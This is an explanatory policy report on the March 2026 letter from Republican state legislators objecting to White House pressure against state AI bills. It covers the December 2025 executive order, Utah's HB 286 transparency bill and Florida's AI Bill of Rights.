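# The March 2026 letter from Republican state legislators asking Trump to stop pressing Utah and other states over AI bills

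## Why were the White House and the states at odds over AI laws?

On March 3, 2026, 51 Republican state legislators from 22 states sent President Donald Trump a letter asking the White House to stop trying to block state laws on artificial intelligence. They objected in particular to pressure on lawmakers in Utah, where a Republican had sponsored an AI bill that the White House opposed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the advocacy group that organised the letter, published it with all the signers' names.

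The White House and the states disagreed about who gets to make the rules for AI. Federalism divides power between the national government and the states. Some powers belong to one level alone and others, such as taxing and borrowing, belong to both, so it is often hard to tell who may legislate on a given subject, as National Geographic notes. When federal and state law conflict, the federal law displaces the state law, and the state can no longer enforce it. Lawyers call this preemption. According to *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), a primer written for Congress, Congress can expressly bar the states from a subject, or courts can infer that intention from the way a federal law works.

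An executive order is weaker than a law passed by Congress. It is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can revoke it alone. Sehgal (2026), in *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for Vermont's legislature, adds that an order cannot directly preempt a state law, although a federal regulation can. Anyone who wanted to override state AI laws all at once therefore needed Congress, and the effort began there.

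### Two defeats in Congress

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the centre of Trump's domestic agenda. The House passed the bill on May 22, as McDermott Will & Emery reported in *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* (2025). The moratorium would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". It would have applied to both existing and new laws, in fields including facial recognition, hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

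The Senate could not accept the provision as it stood because Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and Senate rules bar anything that is mainly not about the budget from such bills. So Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on funding. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" on AI regulation to stay eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (Morgan and Shepardson, 2025) puts the fund at $500 million.

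Cruz then struck a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about the pause's effect on state child safety and privacy laws. The deal would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted some kinds of law, provided they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn backed out a day later and offered an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted her amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025.

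People arguing over preemption have often cited the 99–1 vote since. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, so Cruz voted to strike his own provision. The vote followed the collapse of a deal during an all-night session, and it does not show that 99 senators opposed every form of preemption. Republican leaders were trying again within five months.

In the meantime, the administration had signalled that it would also use federal funding to discourage "burdensome" state rules. Lattof (2026) told Colorado's legislators in *Artificial Intelligence* that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, included this approach.

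The second attempt in Congress came that November, when Trump publicly urged lawmakers to block state AI regulation and suggested doing so through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so a provision that gets into the text is hard to stop. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the push, and Republican congressional leaders supported it. The large AI companies also wanted a federal standard that would override state rules.

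It was never clear exactly what they wanted Congress to enact. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* described a flurry of competing drafts, including one with language mirroring California's new AI law. The leaders of the committees that write the defence bill were wary of all of them. Republican and Democratic attorneys general from 35 states and the District of Columbia wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the idea. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* quoted their warning of "disastrous consequences" if states lost their laws and Congress had put nothing in their place. On December 2, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and said Republicans were looking for another, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

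### What the December order does

The White House had held back a draft executive order in November while its allies tried to use the defence bill instead. Nine days after Scalise's remark, Trump signed a revised version. The December order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), declares a policy of keeping the United States ahead in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Because the president can only instruct federal officials, each of its measures directs a federal agency to act.

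Under Section 3, the attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, a Justice Department unit whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates commerce between the states, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the unit on January 9, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026).

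Section 4 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, and laws to refer to the task force. Trump did not define "onerous", but he required the list to include, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The disclosure item is important because many state AI laws are essentially disclosure laws. The legislators sent the March letter eight days before the deadline, the same week that Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that the list was expected within days.

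Section 5 of the order ties federal funding to states' AI laws. A state with an AI law on the "onerous" list is ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", a phrase that leaves the limit unspecified. Non-deployment funds are what remains of each state's share after it has paid for building networks. The NTIA's *Statement by Assistant Secretary Roth* (2026), from the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, put the programme's savings at $21 billion. Commenters had suggested spending them on things like workforce training and public safety communications. Section 5 also requires every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it may reserve them for states that have passed no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding promise not to enforce the ones they have.

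Two smaller assignments went to independent regulators. The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission must explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

Nearly all of these measures apply to laws that states have already passed. Section 4 covers "existing" laws, and the task force can sue only over laws that have been enacted. Only the grant conditions affect states that have not yet passed a law, by giving them a reason to hold off. The order contains no procedure for opposing a bill that a legislature is still debating.

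Under Section 8, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, were to draft a recommendation to Congress for legislation creating a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The order's only exceptions apply to this recommendation, which "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or other topics to be decided later.

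The order's exception for child safety applies only to what two White House advisers may propose to Congress, and Congress can ignore the proposal. Sections 3, 4 and 5 do not repeat the exception. On the text alone, the Justice Department could sue over a state's child-safety law, and the Commerce Department could list that law as onerous and withhold broadband money because of it. A state could not go to court to enforce the exception either, because under its closing section the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

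Sacks gave a more generous account at the signing. The adviser said of children's safety laws, "we're not pushing back on that", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. He was describing how the administration would use its discretion, and he may have been sincere, but the order's enforcement sections contain no such commitment. A commentary on the National Education Policy Center's site accused Sacks of deliberately misleading Republican governors about this. Mintz, a law firm that follows AI policy, wrote in its *White House AI Policy Update* that the order does not categorically exempt a state law because its sponsors invoke child safety. The order's wording supports Mintz's reading but doesn't show whether Sacks misled anyone on purpose.

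### The case for a single rule

The administration's main argument is that if each state writes its own AI law, a company that offers one product nationwide has to learn and follow up to fifty sets of rules. Trump's order singled out start-ups, with reason, since a company of ten people cannot spread the cost of a compliance department over as many customers as a large company can. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) quoted the president as saying at the signing that if companies "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states, you can forget it".

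A related worry is that one big state could set AI policy for the rest. Developers may find it cheaper to build a single model that meets the strictest state's standard than to maintain several versions. California legislators could then set policy for people in Ohio, who can't vote for them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet issued with the order, objects to letting "the most restrictive States" dictate national policy. Defenders of state power need to answer this objection because it is also an argument for self-government.

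Trump and Sacks also held that the United States is in a race with China that it must win, and that American companies would have to deal with fifty governments while Chinese companies deal with one. In the order, Trump added an ideological objection to a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems. In his view, the law might push AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal results.

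Parts of the case are overstated. The fact sheet warns of more than 1,000 state AI bills, but most bills never become law. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, counted roughly 100 that became law in 2025, most of them aimed at concrete problems such as how state agencies should use AI. "Approvals" is also a loose description of what the main state laws require. On the day of the signing, CBS News' *Trump signs executive order to block "excessive" state AI regulations* listed four states with AI rules that apply across the private sector, and described laws that limit the collection of some personal information and require more transparency. Complying with such laws costs money, and complying with fifty versions would cost more, but these duties are far less demanding than having to obtain a licence to operate.

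The same list created a political difficulty because it included two states run by Republicans, Utah and Texas, along with Colorado and California. Trump's examples of unreasonable regulators at the signing were California, New York and Illinois, all run by Democrats.

### Why the states had not waited

States were writing AI laws because Congress was not. Lattof found in January 2026 that no federal law regulating AI had passed and that national policy came mostly from executive orders. Congress had passed narrower measures, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025 against sexual deepfakes, but none that set general duties for AI companies. PYMNTS cited an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures who called Congress's inaction a key driver of the state bills and compared the situation to data privacy, where states had also gone ahead without a federal standard.

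Meanwhile, employers, landlords, lenders and health insurers were already using automated systems to help make decisions about people, and the systems made mistakes. States had made it a crime to generate sexual images of someone without consent, limited AI in political advertising, and restricted how insurers use it to decide claims. California went furthest, requiring major developers to explain how they plan to reduce potentially catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Using a broader count, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 46 states enacted 159 AI laws during 2025, too many states for the laws to have come from only one party.

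Republican legislators gave much the same reasons as everyone else. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Pennsylvania state senator Tracy Pennycuick said of Washington, "I'm sorry. It just takes too long." She had sponsored a bill to make AI companies prevent their chatbots from encouraging self-harm. Texas state senator Angela Paxton agreed with the White House that a patchwork of state laws should be avoided. She liked the idea of a strong federal law but wanted states to keep their powers until there was one.

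Paxton's position shows how narrow the disagreement could be. Both he and Trump addressed the period before a national standard exists. Paxton concluded that states had to set their own rules until then, while Trump's order said federal officials must "check the most onerous and excessive laws" coming from the states.

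## What had the White House done in Utah and Florida?

Utah worked with the AI industry while regulating it. Its AI policy office gave companies some protection from liability while they worked with the state on new rules. In 2024 Utah passed the first state law aimed specifically at generative AI, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. The law made companies disclose when people were dealing with an AI system.

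In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) traces the bill to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. His family is suing OpenAI and alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Fiefia told the House that OpenAI had not followed its own safety protocols, and much of HB 286 is meant to make companies write down such protocols and follow them.

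### What HB 286 would have required

The committee that heard the bill approved a revised version, the first substitute, published as the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). It defined a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trained one was a "frontier developer", but most of the duties applied only to a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue of at least $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. The bill exempted universities' academic research.

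Each large developer would have had to publish a public safety plan on its website. The plan had to cover "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model would materially contribute to a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or destroyed more than $1 billion of property. The definition covered only three ways this could happen. The model could help someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

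The plan had to explain how the company tested for these dangers, what it did about the ones it found, and how it used outside assessors. It also had to cover how the company secured unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. The company had to address risks from models it used only internally, including the risk that a model would get around the company's oversight.

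Large developers also needed a second document, a child protection plan, if they ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users and minors were likely to be among them. The test was whether the chatbot might behave in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly injuring a minor or causing a minor severe emotional distress. The 10^26 threshold applied here to the company, not the particular model, so a large developer could not avoid the duty by running its chatbot on a smaller model. No part of the bill covered a firm that built a companion chatbot on someone else's model, however many teenagers used it. Fiefia had a separate bill, HB 438, for companion chatbots.

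Suppose a company earned $2 billion last year, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and runs a chatbot with five million monthly users, many of them teenagers. HB 286 would have required it to post both plans. Before releasing a new model, it would also have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, for instance whether it had tested the model's ability to help make a biological weapon, what the tests found, and how far outside evaluators took part. Before adding the model to its chatbot, it would have had to publish a similar summary about risks to children. It could have redacted trade secrets or material that endangered national security, as long as it described what kind of material it removed and why, and kept the original for five years.

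If the company learned on June 1 that its chatbot had recklessly caused a 15-year-old severe emotional distress, it would have had until June 16 to report this to the state's AI policy office. The same 15-day limit applied to "critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a frontier model's weights. If a critical incident put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company had 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety agency. The 24-hour rule did not cover child safety incidents, which is a little odd because Adam Raine's death helped prompt the bill.

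Every three months, the company would also have had to send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It could not punish employees for reporting a danger or a violation through the bill's procedures, and it had to give them an anonymous way to report internally. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered by the main duties, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

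A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trained an equally large model would still have been prohibited from making materially misleading statements about the risks or retaliating against whistleblowers. But it would not have had to produce plans, summaries or incident reports, and the civil penalties would not have applied to it.

The threshold resolves the administration's concern that state AI laws crush start-ups, but not its objection to fifty different sets of rules. Axios' *Scoop* noted that the bill resembled California's transparency law, which David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had already criticised as part of a patchwork. Companies that already complied with California's law might have found Utah's version cheap to follow, but a third or tenth state could have added its own variations. Fiefia's bill partly allowed for this by letting the policy office set up alternative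 procedures if equivalent or stricter federal reporting rules were introduced.

Within Utah, people argued mostly about whether HB 286 regulated how companies develop AI. Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, said it did not. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) quotes his summary of what companies would have to do: "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe." Kirk Cullimore, the state Senate's Republican majority leader and main voice on AI, thought the bill would influence how companies built future models, whereas Utah had always tried to regulate only what existing models did.

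Both had a point, because the bill required more than an ordinary disclosure rule would but much less than a licence. It did not let state officials block a model or order changes to it, and it set no minimum level of safety for models. But a company had to "implement" and "comply with" its plan as well as publish it, and the plan had to cover the decision to release a model and the company's use of it before release. A developer with no testing programme would have had to create one.

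### How the bill stalled in the Utah House

Majority leader Cullimore voiced doubts about HB 286 before the White House had said anything publicly about it. In January he told the Deseret News, in an article carried as KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026), that the bill could "conflict with the intent of the executive order" issued in December. He did not rule the bill out, but he wanted changes. Senate leaders also told the paper that the White House had "backed away" from challenging Utah's existing approach in court.

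Fiefia could cite a poll in which more than 90 percent of Utah voters supported every component of the bill. Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two groups that campaign for AI safety laws, had commissioned it. People also tend to say yes when a pollster asks whether companies should disclose dangers. Secure AI Project's policy director, Scott Wisor, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also helped Fiefia present the bill to a House committee on January 27.

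The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list several parents' and child-safety advocates who spoke in favour of the bill. TechNet, a technology trade association, and the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, spoke against it. Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the institute, had argued in the Deseret News that market pressure already pushes AI companies to fix their products. He thought Fiefia was blaming AI for deeper mental health problems among young people, and warned that controlling what chatbots tell people could violate the First Amendment. The committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members not voting.

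HB 286 came up on February 5 for its third reading, the stage at which the House takes its final vote on a bill. The House never held that vote. Casey Snider, its Republican majority leader, moved to "circle" the bill, which sets it aside without defeating it. PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill tracker's copy of the legislative history, dates the circling to February 5, a week before the White House memo. KUER also reported on February 19 that the bill had been stuck since the beginning of the month. Utah Public Radio mistakenly places the circling a few days after the White House announced its opposition.

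White House officials may already have been talking to Fiefia by then. Axios, which broke the story shortly after the memo, reported that they had held several conversations with him over the previous two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward. Two weeks before the memo was January 29, so the first conversations could have come just before or after the circling. According to Axios' anonymous source, the administration proposed no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and a White House official indicated that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him. The source was describing other people's conversations, but the memo fits the account well.

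The memo, the White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), came from the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles relations with state and local governments. In its single sentence, the office says it is "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo contains no legal argument or threat and mentions no provision of the bill. It is dated February 12, but the law firm Mintz gave the date as February 15 and repeated the mistake in *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Axios reported that the memo went to Cullimore, the senator who had already expressed doubts.

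The memo had no legal force, and "unfixable" is a strange word for a bill with two separable halves. If the White House disliked the catastrophic-risk half, Fiefia could have cut it and kept the child protection plan, a subject on which the administration said it was not fighting the states. He could also have narrowed the reporting duties if those were the problem. Officials ruled out any repair, which left people to guess at their objection.

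Two Utah Republicans offered national security as the reason. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised it, but he did not explain when KUER asked. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, told reporters that he could understand the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". But HB 286 placed no duties on federal agencies, excluded the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, and let companies withhold information on national security grounds. One could still argue that weapons-related testing of AI models is a federal matter and that a Utah state office should not collect reports about it, but the administration's memo did not make that argument.

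Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, suspected another motive. The White House was preparing a proposal for a national AI law, and Toscano told The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that strong protections in Republican states would raise the standard Congress had to match. Opposing even a modest transparency bill would keep that standard low. This is a critic's inference, which nobody in the administration has confirmed, but it would explain why officials objected to the whole bill instead of asking for amendments.

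HB 286 was still circled when March began. On March 3, the day the legislators sent their letter, the House took the bill off the floor calendar and returned it to the House Rules Committee. That committee can recommend putting a bill back on the calendar, but March 3 was Day 42 of the 45-day session, and the Utah Legislature's *House Schedule* (2026) notes that the House may not consider its own bills after that day. Even if Trump had agreed to everything in the letter the next morning, the House could not have passed HB 286 without setting aside its own rules. On March 6, the last day of the session, the House struck the bill's enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal effect, and filed it with the bills that had not passed.

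News reports conflicted on what happened to the bill. On March 6, Axios' *What we're watching on the last day of the legislative session* (2026) still described its fate as uncertain. An early version of KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* said it had passed, which KSL later corrected. The bill never reached the Senate, though some accounts say it failed there. Utah Public Radio reports that it died in the House, BillTrack50 (2026) records the March 6 filing in the House, and the Better Utah Institute's tracker shows no Senate stage. The confusion probably comes from Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, which did fail in the Senate.

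### How much difference did the memo make?

Supporters of HB 286 blamed the White House for the bill's failure. Melissa McKay, a child-safety advocate who had testified for the bill, told Axios that the memo created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". Campaigners in Utah put up billboards attacking Sacks. KSL ran a headline saying the White House had knocked the bill down.

The White House memo can't have caused the House to set HB 286 aside, because the House had done so a week earlier, but it may have helped keep the bill from coming back. Setting a bill aside, or "circling" it, is often temporary. The Senate circled HB 438 on March 4 and took it up again the next day. The House had almost four weeks to return to HB 286 and did not. In that time House Speaker Schultz publicly expressed sympathy for the administration's objections and said the House would keep studying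 the bill, while promising that it would "for sure" move forward with HB 438. His comments are the best evidence that the White House mattered, because as the chamber's most powerful member he had a large say in what it did next.

The White House probably ended HB 286's chance of a House vote in 2026, but it is much less clear that the bill would have become law otherwise. It still needed to pass the Senate, where Majority Leader Cullimore had raised his own objections in January. Cullimore sponsored HB 438 in the Senate and preferred its approach of regulating chatbots that people were already using. That bill passed the House 68–1 on February 20. The Senate rejected it 12–15 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). Since Cullimore's support was not enough to pass HB 438, HB 286 could well have failed in the Senate too.

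Fiefia told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of a "future partnership and dialogue", and after the session he said he would spend the coming months refining the approach with industry. As a Republican legislator who hoped to try again, he had good reason to be polite, so these statements are weak evidence of how much pressure he felt.

### Florida's AI Bill of Rights

Florida's bill, SB 482, the *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights*, was sponsored by Republican state senator Tom Leek and backed by Governor Ron DeSantis. It dealt mainly with the services people use and hardly at all with the training of frontier models. Minors would have needed a parent's consent to open an account with a companion chatbot, which Leek described as a bot built "to sustain a relationship with a user that may seem real". Chatbot operators would have had to remind users periodically that they were not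 talking to a person.

Other parts of the bill covered political advertising made with AI, the use of people's names and likenesses without permission, and AI teaching tools in schools. The Center Square's *DeSantis' artificial intelligence regulations stall in House* reported that the bill would have barred AI companies from selling or disclosing users' personal information. It would also have barred state agencies from signing contracts with AI firms tied to a "foreign country of concern" such as China. The state's Department of Legal Affairs asked for six new staff, at a cost of $987,062, to handle the extra work it expected.

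The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, objected that the bill would add to companies' compliance costs "without delivering clear safety benefits". The White House seemed to have less reason to object than it had in Utah, because Trump had told his advisers in the December order not to propose preempting state laws on two of the bill's main subjects, child safety and the state's own purchases of AI.

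In February The Daily Signal reported that the White House had nonetheless contacted Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, and members of his staff about opposing the bill. The report relied on unnamed sources, and no document like the Utah memo has become public. A White House official replied that the administration supported AI regulation that protects minors and that any reporting to the contrary was "fatally flawed". In the published reply, the official did not say whether anyone had called Perez.

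Perez needed little persuading, if any. He told reporters that he had "massive concerns with the state's ability to deal with anything in tech" and thought the federal government should handle AI. A source close to the House leadership told The Daily Signal that Perez had opposed the bill before he heard from the White House. The source had an interest in showing that the speaker made up his own mind, but Perez's conduct was consistent with that account. The House version of the bill, HB 1395, was due to go before four committees, and none of them took it up, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Senate approves House-obstructed ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026). The Daily Signal wrongly reported that Perez had sent the bill through four committees.

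The Senate was far more supportive. Its committees approved SB 482 by 10–0 and 18–0, and the full chamber passed it 35–2 on March 4, the day after the legislators sent their letter to Trump. One of the two opponents, Erin Grall, had tried and failed to require parents to opt in before schools give children access to AI teaching tools, so a no vote did not necessarily mean a senator wanted less regulation.

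Earlier on the day of the Senate vote, Perez told reporters that the House and the White House had both been "pretty clear publicly" about AI, and that he trusted the White House to act on protecting children "at the right time". The bill went to the House on March 5 and, according to the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), died there on March 13 without a vote.

White House contact looks less decisive in Florida than in Utah. The House speaker could keep the bill off the floor by himself, he had said openly why he would, and there is no sign that a phone call changed his mind. But his own view is hard to separate from the White House's influence. His spokeswoman, Amelia Angleton, told The Daily Signal that he believed states should not interfere with Trump's "ability to lead on this important issue". A speaker who believes that will be guided by a public executive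 order, so the White House may have needed only to encourage him.

DeSantis tried again in April, calling a special session whose purposes included AI safeguards. Senators passed a refiled bill, SB 2-D, by 37–1 on April 28, with Grall again opposed (Costeines, 2026, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*). Perez refused to take up the subject. He gave a procedural reason this time, that nobody had filed a bill on it before the session began, and limited the House to redrawing congressional districts. DeSantis complained that "not a single Republican House member could even be bothered to file a bill".

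Mitchell (2026) notes in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* that Leading the Future, a political fund linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had endorsed Perez the week before. His opposition was already public by February, so the endorsement cannot explain it. Jason Brodeur, who had filed the Senate's new version, told Mitchell that the bill was "probably dead" for now but that he expected the legislature to face the issue every year.

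## What did the letter say and ask for?

The March letter has five paragraphs, a line of thanks, three footnotes and the signatures. The signers wrote to Trump as supporters and began by saying that they "strongly support" his administration's commitment to American leadership in AI. They also praised the White House for its work on the AI Action Plan, its strategy of July 2025, and for "protecting our citizens from emerging risks". The praise about risks has some basis. In the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), David Sacks and two colleagues promised to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", though they gave more space to winning what they called a race for global dominance.

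In the letter's third sentence, the legislators said they were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing lawmakers "in Utah and other states" to abandon bills meant to reduce "risks at leading AI labs" and protect people from AI's worst harms. One footnote cites a New York Post story about Utah, and another cites The Daily Signal's story about the White House and Florida's House speaker. The second footnote is the letter's only reference to Florida, and it names only the state's governor, DeSantis. The signers may also have had other states in mind, since The Daily Signal had reported fears that the White House would interfere next in Tennessee and Nebraska, where legislators were considering similar bills.

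In the second paragraph, the signers listed their constituents' worries. Parents feared that young people would come across deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) and "manipulative design practices". The signers did not define that phrase, which usually means features that steer people's choices or keep them using a product longer than they intended. Consumers wanted to know when they were dealing with a machine. Communities were concerned about how fast companies were building data centres on local land.

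This is a strange list for a letter prompted largely by HB 286, a bill mainly about catastrophic risks and chatbots that harm minors. Florida's bill, which includes reminders for chatbot users, fits the list better. Only the phrase "risks at leading AI labs" clearly refers to the catastrophic-risk half of HB 286, and the signers did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or models escaping control. They probably wanted examples that would work in any state, since a legislator who has never thought about frontier models may well have heard from voters about deepfakes or a new data centre.

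In the third paragraph, the signers appealed to federalism. They called the states "laboratories of democracy", an old phrase for the idea that one state can try a policy while the others watch. They warned that efforts to "freeze state policymaking", or to discourage states from passing laws, "risk infringing on states' rights". Utah legislators of both parties had also said in a 2025 letter that the moratorium would "freeze progress", FOX 13 reported. "Freeze" fits the moratorium better because it would have been binding. A memo and some phone calls can't freeze anything by themselves, so "discourage" is a more accurate word for what the White House did in Utah.

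The signers said they "understand and appreciate" the administration's interest in preventing inconsistent regulations. But they said recent attempts to halt state bills looked like "an effort to prevent the passage of measures holding the tech industry accountable".

That is an accusation about motive, and the only evidence the signers offered for it was the two news stories. They could have made a stronger case by pointing out that White House officials called Fiefia's bill unfixable. If the officials had cared only about consistency, they could have asked him to match it to California's law. An administration official also said, in the Daily Signal story that the signers footnoted, that the White House's science office opposes state AI laws because it believes they harm tech companies. This is close to what the signers alleged, although someone sincerely worried about a patchwork of state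 laws would also say that it harms companies.

### Two requests and an offer

The letter's two requests are in one sentence of the fifth paragraph. In the first, the 51 Republicans ask the White House to "discontinue efforts to block state AI laws, including those advanced ...". Read literally, the word "including" means the request also covers AI laws from outside Republican states, such as California's and Colorado's.

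The added words about Republican legislatures are also a mild reproach. As Axios noted, Trump had named only Colorado in the December order, which led people to expect that his administration would target Democratic states. But the words make the two bills behind the letter sound better supported than they were. On March 3, neither bill had passed a chamber, and Republican House leaders in both states were holding them back.

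It is unclear how much the signers wanted the White House to stop, and they may not all have meant the same thing. They may have meant only what their first paragraph described, officials pressuring legislators over pending bills. But "efforts to block state AI laws" could also include lawsuits against laws already in force and the withholding of grants, and to stop those Trump would have had to give up most of the December order.

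Second, the letter asks the White House to "engage with us as partners in shaping a framework" that protects Americans and strengthens US leadership. The signers proposed no meeting or deadline, and they did not say whether the framework would be a federal law, a model bill for states to copy or something looser. They also did not ask to help draft the recommendation to Congress that the December order required from Sacks and Michael Kratsios, which was the obvious place to influence a national framework.

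Two signers had given some idea of what they meant by partnership. When Utah state senator Heidi Balderree opposed the moratorium in 2025, she said it "undermines the spirit of cooperative governance", according to KSL's *Some Utah GOP lawmakers push back against federal pause on AI laws*. Ohio representative Thad Claggett, who had a bill to deny AI any form of legal personhood, told Axios in the week of the letter that he would ask the White House for input at some point, but not until the bill was ready.

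Apart from their two requests, the signers called themselves "ready partners" in working with federal officials "to promote consistency and clarity where appropriate". This offer partly answers the administration's complaint about fifty sets of rules. States could, for example, use the same definitions or accept a safety report that a company had already filed elsewhere. But the signers didn't name any rules they would align or say who would decide what was "appropriate". They could hardly have promised more, since none of them could bind a legislature.

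### What the signers left out

The legislators did not cite HB 286 by number or quote the memo against it, and they did not ask Trump to withdraw the December order. They also did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force, the broadband money or the Commerce Department's coming list of "onerous" state laws. The words "Congress" and "preemption" do not appear in the letter.

These gaps are easy to miss in the news coverage. Nexstar Media's *GOP state lawmakers urge White House to halt efforts* (2026), a same-day article from The Hill, quoted the letter accurately but also explained the task force and the broadband conditions as background, which a hurried reader might have taken for the legislators' own complaints. ARI, the group that organised the letter, was blunter in its own press release. Rocco's *50+ GOP Lawmakers Urge Trump to Allow States to Lead on AI* put Florida next to Utah in a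 headline about White House moves to "quash" AI legislation.

The signers also seemed open to a federal standard, writing that state experiments "can inform national frameworks". They did not say whether it should displace state laws or set a minimum that states could exceed. Fiefia had been more definite in December. KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* quotes him as supporting "a singular national framework", provided Congress wrote it, and as objecting to "unilateral action that threatens state funding". The signers chose not to mention state funding, though a Republican could evidently raise the issue in public.

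The legislators praised the White House's Action Plan but, in their oddest omission, did not quote its statement that the federal government should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. That line would have strongly supported their appeal to Trump on states' rights. LawAI, a research group on AI and law, read this passage as a rejection of the moratorium's "maximalist position".

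The signers may have missed the sentence, or they may have left it out because of its first half, which is the plan's warning about federal money for states with "burdensome" rules. Quoting the second half would have invited a reply about the first. The word "prudent" would also have let officials answer that HB 286 was not a prudent law.

### Why cite the January order?

The signers cited only one Trump order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), in a footnote to their claim that state AI laws fit the president's "stated goals of promoting human flourishing while accelerating innovation". In the order, signed three days after his January 2025 inauguration, Trump revoked AI policies that he considered barriers to innovation and told his advisers to write what became the AI Action Plan. The order does not mention state laws. It contains the phrase "human flourishing" but not "accelerating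 innovation". The closest match is a heading in the Action Plan, "Accelerate AI Innovation".

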